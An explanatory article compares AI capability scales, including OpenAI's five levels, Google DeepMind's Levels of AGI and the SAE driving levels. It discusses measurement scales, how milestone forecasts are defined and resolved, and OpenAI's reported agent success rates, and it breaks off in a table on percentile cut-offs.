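# Level 5 and artificial superintelligence as forecast milestones: how AI capability levels are defined, ranked and dated

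## Background: what a capability level is and which scales have a Level 5

A capability level is a named stage on a scale that sorts AI systems by what they can do. Companies, researchers and standards bodies have drawn up a number of these scales, many of them numbered up to 5. Forecasters often predict when AI will reach the top stage, which they call "Level 5" or "artificial superintelligence". Level 5 means superintelligence on some scales and has little to do with it on others, but forecasters sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

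OpenAI presented a five-level scale of AI capability to its staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward `Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). Its Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organization, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), defines Level 5 as outperforming 100% of humans. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard for driving automation, contains an older and better-known Level 5 for cars.

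| Scale | Name of Level 5 | What a system at Level 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organizations | Does the work of an organization |
| Google DeepMind | Superhuman | Outperforms every human, at one task or at a wide range of them |
| SAE driving automation | Full Driving Automation | Drives wherever and whenever a typically skilled driver reasonably could |

Morris and colleagues think a Level 5 self-driving car would probably rank as a Level 4 or Level 5 *narrow* AI on their own scale, meaning that it would be outstanding at one clearly scoped task. Their paper also contains a second scale for how much independence people give a system, whose Level 5 is a fully autonomous agent. A system can rank high on the first scale and low on the second, since a developer could build a very capable system and choose to give it little independence. "Level 5 on DeepMind's scale" is therefore ambiguous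 unless the writer specifies which of the two scales is meant.

Another scale, in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), has a fifth level called Superintelligence, which requires outperforming teams of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks tested, along with sustained self-improvement. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rank AI agents by generality, meaning the breadth of what they can do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that DeepMind's scheme classifies systems only as narrow or general, although breadth comes in degrees. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has only three levels, with "Superhuman AGI" at Level 2 and "Ultimate AGI" above it. Readers therefore need to know which scale is being used to match a level's number to its name.

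Two broader terms are common in the debate about AI levels, though not every scale has a stage named after them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Both definitions are imprecise, which matters when someone forecasts a date. As Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*, "human-level" leaves open which humans and which capabilities are meant. The definition of ASI also leaves open how far above people a system must be.

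Definitions of AGI vary widely. When Morris and colleagues placed existing definitions on their own scale, most fell at Level 2, the level of a median skilled adult. One definition, under which the chatbots of 2023 already counted as AGI, fell at Level 1. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was closer to Level 4. No stage on OpenAI's own five-level scale is called AGI, which prompted Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, to ask where AGI had gone.

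### Labels, ranks and measurements

Once stages have numbers, people speak of being halfway to Level 5, or of climbing one level a year. Whether such statements mean anything depends on what kind of scale the numbers form. The usual classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and sorted scales by how freely one can change the numerals without invalidating the scale.

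On a *nominal* scale, the numbers are only names. Stevens's example is the numbering of football players. Two players could swap numbers without either becoming better or worse. One can do little more with such numbers than count the members of each class and find the most common class.

An *ordinal* scale adds rank. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, and so is the hardness scale for minerals that Stevens cites. We know the runner in second place finished behind the winner, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a second or a minute. Any renumbering that keeps the order works as well as the original. Medians and percentiles are valid on an ordinal scale, but strictly speaking, averages are not.

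An *interval* scale has equal steps, so averages and standard deviations make sense. In Celsius, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same size as the difference between 20 and 30. Ratios still do not make sense, because the zero point is a convention. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees. Replacing every value *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, loses no information. Stevens's fourth type, the *ratio* scale, is for quantities such as length and weight that have a true zero. It is the only one of his scales on which one thing can correctly be called double another.

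*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the principle behind all this, which is to use only statistics whose meaning stays the same when one legitimate numbering replaces another. Averages of ordinal levels can violate it. Suppose one company has three AI systems, at Levels 1, 2 and 4 of an ordinal scale, and a rival has three systems all at Level 3. The averages are 2.33 and 3, so the rival is ahead. If the five levels are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, which keeps their order, the first company's average rises to 4.33 while the rival's stays at 3. The first company now leads, although no system has changed. The medians, 2 and 3, favour the rival under both numberings.

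Calendar dates form an interval scale (Stevens uses them as an example), so subtracting 2024 from 2026 is meaningful. Levels are at best ordinal unless someone shows that the steps between them are equal. If a company reached Level 2 in one year and Level 3 in the next, forecasters can't infer that Level 4 is a year away, because the step from Level 3 to Level 4 may be ten times the size of the step from Level 2 to Level 3.

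Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rules in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They complain that people kept using his categories for almost fifty years without answering the classical criticisms of them or considering later developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores, and he thought outlawing the practice would do no good. He said the error grows as the steps become more unequal.

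That defence of averaging is reasonable where the steps are roughly even, but it is hard to extend to AI levels because none of the three scales in the table includes a way to check that its steps are equal. SAE International goes further and classes its driving levels as nominal rather than ordinal, which also rules out calling a car "Level 4.7".

### What a benchmark is

Placing a system on a scale requires testing it, usually with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Testers give the benchmark to different systems under the same conditions so that the scores are comparable. A benchmark might be a set of mathematics problems with known answers or a collection of faulty programs that a system has to repair.

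To turn a benchmark score into a capability level, the benchmark's designers have to decide what the tasks are, how many a system must pass, whether any are compulsory, and whom to use for comparison. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their paper settles few of these questions. They define their performance levels by percentiles of skilled adults, but they propose no benchmark and hesitate to set a pass mark such as 90% of tasks. They expect the right figure to be very high but probably short of 100%, reasoning that individual people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything.

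Comparing a system with people also requires deciding which tools the people may use. Morris and colleagues note that testing a self-driving car against a person who drives without any modern safety aids would not be the most informative comparison, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some of them. Similarly, an accountant could be tested with or without a spreadsheet or an AI assistant. This choice can determine whether a system beats the human standard.

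Benchmarks are also better at ruling out a general level than at confirming one. Finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to rule it out, but no finite list of tasks can confirm it, because a general system could attempt indefinitely many others. Morris and colleagues propose a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. A system that passes most of them, including the new ones, would count as general for practical purposes, even if some peculiar failure remains undiscovered. This seems sensible, but the system's level then depends partly on how hard the testers have looked for failures.

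Test results can also overstate how well a system performs in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as "Expert" in principle, but noted that it might only be "Competent" in practice because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

A boundary between levels can also be a point on one continuous score instead of a list of tasks, and OpenAI has moved in that direction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders want AI developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, favours basing these thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It gives no values for the thresholds,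 so an outsider cannot yet determine which models are above the first one.

### What a milestone forecast consists of

A milestone forecast needs a defined event, a probability distribution over dates, and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The distribution gives the probability that the event happens in each year, and includes some probability that it never happens. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, which is when *F*(*t*), the probability that the event has happened by time *t*, reaches 0.5. The resolution rule is fixed in advance and specifies which evidence counts, by what deadline, and who rules on unclear cases.

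The median is easy to confuse with the most likely single year. A forecast can be accurately reported by either one, or by the chance of arrival by a given date. For example, at the start of 2027 a hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with another 28% spread thinly over the following fifteen years and 15% left for later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median falls in 2030, because the running total is 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% a year later. She would also say that the milestone probably won't arrive by the end of 2028, since she gives that a 35% chance.

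Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) addressed a similar misunderstanding about *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Distributions of this kind are skewed right, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates. That tail is also why forecasters quote medians rather than averages. A forecast that includes any chance of "never" has no average date, but it still has a median as long as that chance is below one half.

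Readers can't interpret a forecast's probabilities without knowing how the forecast event is defined. In March 2025, Aguirre cited forecasters with good track records who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. He added "by some definition", and pointed to two separate questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, one about "weak" AGI and one about "full" AGI.

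Many public statements leave out some of these parts. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes Altman as saying that AGI is "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". These remarks include no date and no event that an outsider could check, so it is hard to see how they could be proved wrong. Claims that AGI has already been reached can be just as vague. After OpenAI released a new model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. He may have had a definition in mind, but the quoted words don't include a test or anyone to judge the result.

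"Level 5 by 2028" is ambiguous even though it gives a number and a year, because the scales define Level 5 differently. Suppose that at the end of 2028 one AI system has run a small software firm for twelve months without human staff, writing the code, answering customers and filing taxes, but still fails at a fair number of tasks that most adults manage easily. The prediction has arguably come true on OpenAI's scale. It has not come true on DeepMind's scale for general systems, where Level 5 requires outperforming everybody across a wide range of tasks. Running a firm is irrelevant to the driving scale. If the forecaster meant DeepMind's scale but did not specify general systems, the prediction had already been met by 2023, when Morris and colleagues placed AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 among narrow systems.

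Even if both sides agree to use OpenAI's scale, they still need a test for "the work of an organization." A two-person web shop and a teaching hospital are both organizations, and a system might be able to run the web shop years before it could run the hospital. Axios worried at the time that AI companies might merely be replacing one set of vague terms with another, and OpenAI's phrase does seem open to that criticism.

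Someone also has to judge whether a system has reached a given level. If OpenAI judges whether it has reached Level 5, it has a stake in the result. Careful definitions don't remove this problem. SAE International's definitions take up some forty pages, but it still lets the manufacturer assign a level based on what the system was designed to do, because no complete set of tests could verify one.

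Two people could bet, for example, on whether a named panel with no financial tie to any AI developer will have published a finding, by 31 December 2028, that a single AI system beat the best human score on at least 95% of the tasks in a named benchmark, as the benchmark stood on 1 January 2027. Many people would reject this as a definition of superintelligence, and they might be right to, but they could say which part they reject, and the bet would still be settled in January 2029.

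## OpenAI's five levels: stages named after roles

OpenAI's leaders presented the five levels at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported two days later that executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and regarded them as a work in progress. They planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, and might adjust the levels.

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that describes each level in one line. Axios lists all of these descriptions, and Bloomberg's article has slightly more detail.

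| Level | Name | OpenAI's description | Detail in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
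| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

The leaders told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. At the same meeting, an anonymous source told Bloomberg, they demonstrated a research project using GPT-4. OpenAI thought the project showed new skills close to human reasoning, according to the source.

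Journalists disagreed about what the top of the scale represented. Bloomberg's headline was about progress toward "human-level" problem solving, while the headline of *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, in Tom's Guide, described the same levels as five steps to superintelligence. The Decoder equated Level 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Goldman wondered whether AGI was Level 4, Level 5 or a Level 6 that OpenAI had not announced. Quartz wrote that OpenAI was reportedly four steps from human-level AI, which is correct as a count of levels but doesn't measure how much work remains.

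### What the descriptions leave out

All five levels are named after roles, such as agent and organization. Most people know roughly what these do, so employees and investors can follow the scale without training in how to test AI. A role such as running a company for a year is also harder to fake than a high score on a fixed set of questions, which developers can tune a model to achieve.

The disadvantage of naming levels after roles is that people usually judge informally whether somebody fills a role. An employer hiring an accountant relies on a degree, some references and a few months of watching the person work. OpenAI's one-line descriptions omit most of what outsiders would need to check a system's level, such as a set of tasks, a pass mark and a judge.

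Level 1 requires only "conversational language". OpenAI's description sets no minimum range of subjects and no standard for the answers, so a phone company's scripted support bot that can only discuss billing could qualify. OpenAI presumably had in mind something closer to ChatGPT, which can discuss almost anything.

OpenAI compares Level 2 AI to a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools. This comparison is hard to apply because a chemist and a historian with doctorates would do very differently on chemistry problems. Taking away the person's tools also makes the standard easier to meet, since few researchers work without a computer or a library. It is also unclear whether the AI may use tools.

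Bloomberg's article describes Level 3 by how long a system can take actions for a user, which is several days. A script that checks air fares every minute for a week and buys a ticket when the price drops would meet that description, but hardly anybody would rank it above a system that solves doctorate-level problems. To exclude such a script, OpenAI would have to specify how difficult and varied the actions must be and how often they must succeed.

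The two descriptions of Level 4 differ. A program that searches old patents for a chemist aids in invention, but coming up with the new compound is a much greater achievement. It is also unclear whether one invention is enough or the system has to produce them regularly.

OpenAI's description of Level 5 does not specify whether the AI must be able to do the work of a web shop or a hospital, or how much of that work it must do. An insurer could hand everything to AI except a few signatures that the law reserves for people, and it is unclear whether those signatures would keep the AI at Level 4.

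The names also refer to different kinds of things. Conversation and problem solving are skills, acting for days without help is a degree of independence, and inventions and an organization's work are outputs. Outputs depend on skill and independence, but also on money, equipment and other people's cooperation. Because the levels mix these categories, there is no obvious reason why AI systems should reach them in order.

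Independence fits awkwardly in the middle of a capability scale because it depends partly on what the developer permits. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by putting independence on a separate scale.

### Whether the top levels are already superintelligence

One objection to OpenAI's scale is that it passes "human-level" somewhere near the bottom, and that its upper levels amount to superintelligence under a milder name. The argument uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds: minds like a person's but much faster, minds of much better quality, and large collections of lesser minds that together outperform anything that exists now. On this argument, a Level 2 system would fit the first kind because it would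 solve doctorate-level problems far faster than a person. A Level 4 system would fit the second because it would invent things no person had invented, and a Level 5 system would fit the third because it would combine many smaller intelligences.

Headline writers are partly responsible for the milder name. OpenAI's document uses "human-level" only for Level 2, and Bloomberg's article opens by describing the goal as software that can outperform humans.

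The argument is weak for Levels 2 and 4. Bostrom's fast mind can do everything a human mind can do, whereas Level 2 covers only basic problem-solving. A pocket calculator is also much faster than a mathematician at arithmetic, but it can't do the rest of a mathematician's work. Level 4 is about invention, and inventors are by definition the first to make something, but ordinary engineers often do this, so it doesn't require superhuman ability.

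Level 5 is harder to assess. Every existing organization consists of people, so workers of human ability can evidently do an organization's work. Whether many AI agents of human ability could do it depends on how well they coordinate and catch one another's mistakes. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), a report on its own use of AI agents, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a job consists of five such tasks in a row, with independent failures. If nobody checks the work, the whole job succeeds 0.46⁵ of the time, or about 2%. If a checker catches every failure and the agents get up to three attempts at each task, the success rate per task rises to 84%, and the whole job succeeds about 42% of the time.

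Adding more agents therefore helps only if some of them are good at checking, and it is optimistic to assume that a checker never misses a failure. OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). In October 2026 each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026). People still remained central to the research.

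If agents do become as good as people at checking, they could reach Level 5 without being superintelligent. An AI insurer that handled claims about as well as existing insurers would be doing the work of an organization without having to outperform the best human minds at anything. The objection works better as a prediction about what would follow Level 5. The AI's owner could run ten thousand copies day and night, and together they might well outperform every human institution. A forecaster who expects superintelligence shortly after Level 5 may be right, but is making a second forecast, with its own uncertainty about costs, coordination and demand.

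### How OpenAI has used the levels since

At a T-Mobile event on 18 September 2024, ten weeks after the all-hands meeting, Altman said that OpenAI's new model, o1, was taking the company from Level 1 to the beginning of Level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). The model plans its approach before answering. Altman compared it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and expected it to improve a great deal. His wording implies that a level has a beginning and presumably an end, but OpenAI's descriptions don't define either.

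Altman also said the move to Level 2 had taken a while but would make Level 3 possible "relatively quickly". He expected agents to lead to Level 4 systems that can innovate, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, had been more cautious that summer. The Decoder reported that he expected agents to act reliably only with GPT-6, two generations later, and matched this to Level 3.

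Which of them was right depends on how reliable an agent must be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first of the company's reports on its own use of agents, says that the median researcher there was using agents every day by mid-August. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once. These agents could count as Level 3 if they are allowed to ask for help, but not if Level 3 requires several days of unaided work.

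In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced a result that is a good candidate for Level 4. The Erdős unit distance problem, from 1946, is about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'* reported OpenAI's claim that the model had autonomously disproved a long-standing conjecture about the problem, and that leading mathematicians had verified and refined the result. This would count as innovation under either description of Level 4, if one result is enough. Altman presented it as an example of AGI accelerating research.

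OpenAI's model development is a less clear case. The researchers responsible for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights, Infobae reported. Another said the main idea was human but had started working well only after Codex suggested a change. That suggestion certainly aided invention, but whether Codex came up with an innovation is more debatable. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

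OpenAI also wrote a paper on five levels of AGI and kept it confidential. TMCnet, a technology news site, reported that the paper was causing friction with Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI then included terms that depended on AGI. The companies agreed on a new deal in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). TMCnet describes the framework as a challenge to definitions on which a system either is AGI or isn't. If AGI comes in levels, anyone who declares that it has arrived must first choose a level. This would be a change from the 2024 scale, which did not include AGI. While the paper is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it contains the tasks and pass marks that the 2024 descriptions lack.

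According to TechRadar, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, denied in a later note that the company's goal is to automate everything. This is in slight tension with a scale whose top stage is AI doing a whole organization's work, although a company can track a capability without wanting to use it everywhere.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two milestones that, like the five levels, are named after roles, but that also have dates. Altman wrote that the company had set internal goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In the same post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, he added that OpenAI might "totally fail" at this. The new goals are an improvement on the five levels because they have deadlines, so readers can tell whether OpenAI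 has missed them.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. By OpenAI's definition, a research intern works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| Milestone | Kind of work | Amount of work | Part that people play | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, Agents | Actions for a user | Several days of acting | Unspecified | None |
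| Level 4, Innovators | Inventions | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |
| Level 5, Organizations | An organization's work | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |
| Research intern | Well-defined research tasks | Includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | They direct it | September 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | Research on deep learning and alignment | Unspecified | They supervise it | March 2028 |

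"Several days" at Level 3 is how long the AI acts, while "a few days" for the intern is how long a person would need for the same task. An agent might finish three days of human work in an hour, or spend three days on something a person could do in a morning. Human working time is more informative because it roughly measures how much the agent gets done.

The definition still includes no success rate, and the evidence OpenAI discussed in September mostly covered other measures, such as how much researchers spent on agents and how many experiments they ran. To estimate success, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's remark about human intervention concerned tasks of four to eight hours, at most a day's work.

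According to the company's November figures, agents working alone completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. These figures don't refute the September claim, since an intern works under direction and may ask for help. But it would be useful to know how often a directed agent completes a three-day task. Read literally, the definition would be met even if this happened only occasionally.

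The rise from 13% to 35% is also hard to interpret. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers have learned not to delegate tasks the agents would fail, the success rate rises even if the agents are no better. They may equally have begun to delegate harder work, in which case the figures understate the progress.

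Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's figures for broader categories, covering August to October, are 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The role of "intern" is loose enough to cover very uneven abilities, so a manager who knew only the title wouldn't know which tasks to assign.

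OpenAI judged its own progress here, as it does with the five levels. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing figures that make the achievement look more modest, such as the rate of human intervention.

Some OpenAI researchers have compared models with people more informally, by saying which they would rather work with. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. In an internal poll that Infobae reported, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll's comparison is more specific than any in the five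 levels because it specifies the kind of person and the tools that person has. However, the poll covered 28 people judging their own employer's product, and it measured their preferences rather than the model's performance.

The automated researcher is the vaguer of the two milestones, and descriptions of it have varied. Pachocki said in October 2025 that it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* quotes him describing a system capable of "autonomously delivering" research. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* summarized the goal as a fully autonomous system running independent research projects. By September 2026, OpenAI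 was describing a researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) interpreted the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

These descriptions could lead to different verdicts on the same system, although they don't flatly contradict one another. A doctoral student, after all, also works independently under a supervisor. Suppose that in March 2028 an AI system spends six weeks at a time designing experiments, running them and writing up the results, while a person chooses the questions and can stop the work at any point. The system would satisfy OpenAI's wording of September 2026 but fall short of Kahn's description, because it doesn't set its own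 questions. People could also disagree about whether it was "fully autonomous".

OpenAI's vocabulary may change again before then. Its September announcement was largely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with less and less human involvement. Willison (2026) called this OpenAI's "new AGI" in *Research acceleration*, a post on his programming blog. Constantin reported that by the end of November OpenAI's leaders were proposing thresholds measured by perplexity, which is a score rather than a role.

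## Google DeepMind's levels: stages set by how many people a system outperforms

Unlike OpenAI's five levels, the scale that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published eight months earlier, in November 2023, sets thresholds for its levels. It ranks a system's *performance* by the share of people it outperforms, and separately records its *generality*, the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

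| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
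| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is "Competent AGI" at Level 2 and artificial superintelligence at Level 5. Stockfish is at Level 5 but isn't a superintelligence, because it only plays chess.

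A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. That put them at Level 1 overall. They called these placements approximate, and the placements are now out of date because the chatbots that kept their names run on much stronger models.

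### The six principles

Before building the scale, Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew from them six principles that a good definition should satisfy.

"Levels of AGI" proposes defining AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so its definition doesn't require consciousness or a brain-like design. Scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required it.

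Morris and colleagues also want a definition to cover both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are often wrong.

Physical tasks are optional in Google DeepMind's framework. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system with no body would fail that test however intelligent it was. The framework does require abilities described as metacognitive, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help.

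The fourth principle is to judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Laws, ethical objections and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. If an insurer's AI could do all the company's work, including signing the few documents that the law requires people to sign, that legal restriction would not affect the AI's rating here, but it makes the insurer a borderline case for OpenAI's Level 5.

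The tests should also consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. This is in tension with the principle about potential, because potential is easiest to demonstrate in a laboratory with clean questions and plenty of expert help. "Levels of AGI" illustrates the gap with DALL-E 2, which is Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent when most people use it.

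Google DeepMind's last principle is to describe a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. The researchers had in mind the levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary long before any car drove itself everywhere. Describing a path also lets people with different definitions of AGI use one scale, since each can point to the level they mean.

### Why autonomy has its own scale

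Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from 0 to 5 because designers and users choose how much independence to give a capable system. For each autonomy level, they predict which capabilities would make that degree of independence likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | None needed |
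| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and AI automates dull parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
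| 5, Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

The names invite confusion, because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy.

People may reasonably want low autonomy even when they have very capable AI. Morris and colleagues point out that learner drivers would still need a car without automation, as would examiners testing them.

"Levels of AGI" predicts that a narrow system will need a higher performance level than a general one to be useful in the same role. A general system's performance usually varies across tasks, so one at Level 1 overall may be at Level 2 or 3 on the tasks people consult it for.

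The predictions in the last column are guesses from 2023, and the one for agents is the hardest to check. The definition of a Level 5 agent implies that it behaves as intended without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Developers now let AI agents work alone for hours, but OpenAI's agents, whose successes on longer tasks often needed a person to step in, don't clearly meet that definition. Because autonomy is rated separately from performance, a tester can rate the agents' performance without settling this question.

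### How a tester would place a system

To rate a general system, a tester has to choose the tasks and the people to compare it with, find the system's percentile on each task, and apply the cut-off. The 2023 paper leaves decisions at each step to others.

"Levels of AGI" lists the kinds of ability that the tasks should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning, but it doesn't supply a test set. A system's pass rate can also depend on how the tester divides up the tasks. Suppose a system passes six tasks out of ten, and one of the six is writing. If the tester splits writing into fifteen tasks (emails, contracts, sonnets and so on) and the system passes them all, its pass rate rises from 60% to 83% (20 out of 24) without any change in its abilities.

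The cut-offs from Level 2 upwards refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues say that a tester should compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Skilled" is clear enough for literacy, but in many cases it could mean several things. A translation system might outperform 70% of people who speak both Polish and Korean but only 20% of professional translators between the two languages, so it would be rated Competent only if the tester used the first group.

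The general levels are also more demanding than they sound because they compare a system with skilled people. The median lawyer, the median pianist and the median Korean translator are different people, so a system that matched all of them on most tasks would have a range of skills that no human has. It would still be only at Level 2, "Competent AGI".

Finding a system's percentile takes a lot of human data. If fifty people attempt a task, each person is 2% of the sample, so the tester can't tell the 98th percentile from the 99th. A usable estimate needs hundreds of skilled people for each task, working under known conditions and with some reason to try hard. Paying them would be expensive, especially if the tasks take days.

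A system must reach the cut-off on "most" tasks, but the paper does not quantify "most". Suppose a system scores above the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and below the 50th on the other 40. It is Expert if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging, two levels lower, if it means 90%, so two careful testers could rate it differently using the same data.

### What percentiles do to distance

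A percentile is the share of people who score below a given score, so the gap between two percentiles is a poor guide to the gap between the scores themselves. Suppose scores on a test follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115.

| Cut-off | Score needed | Increase from the previous cut-off |
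|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile (Level 2) | 100 | |
| 90th percentile (Level 3) | 119 | 19 |
| 99th percentile (Level 4) | 135 | 16 |
| Best of 1,000 people | About 149 | 14 |
| Best of 8 billion people | About 195 | 60 |

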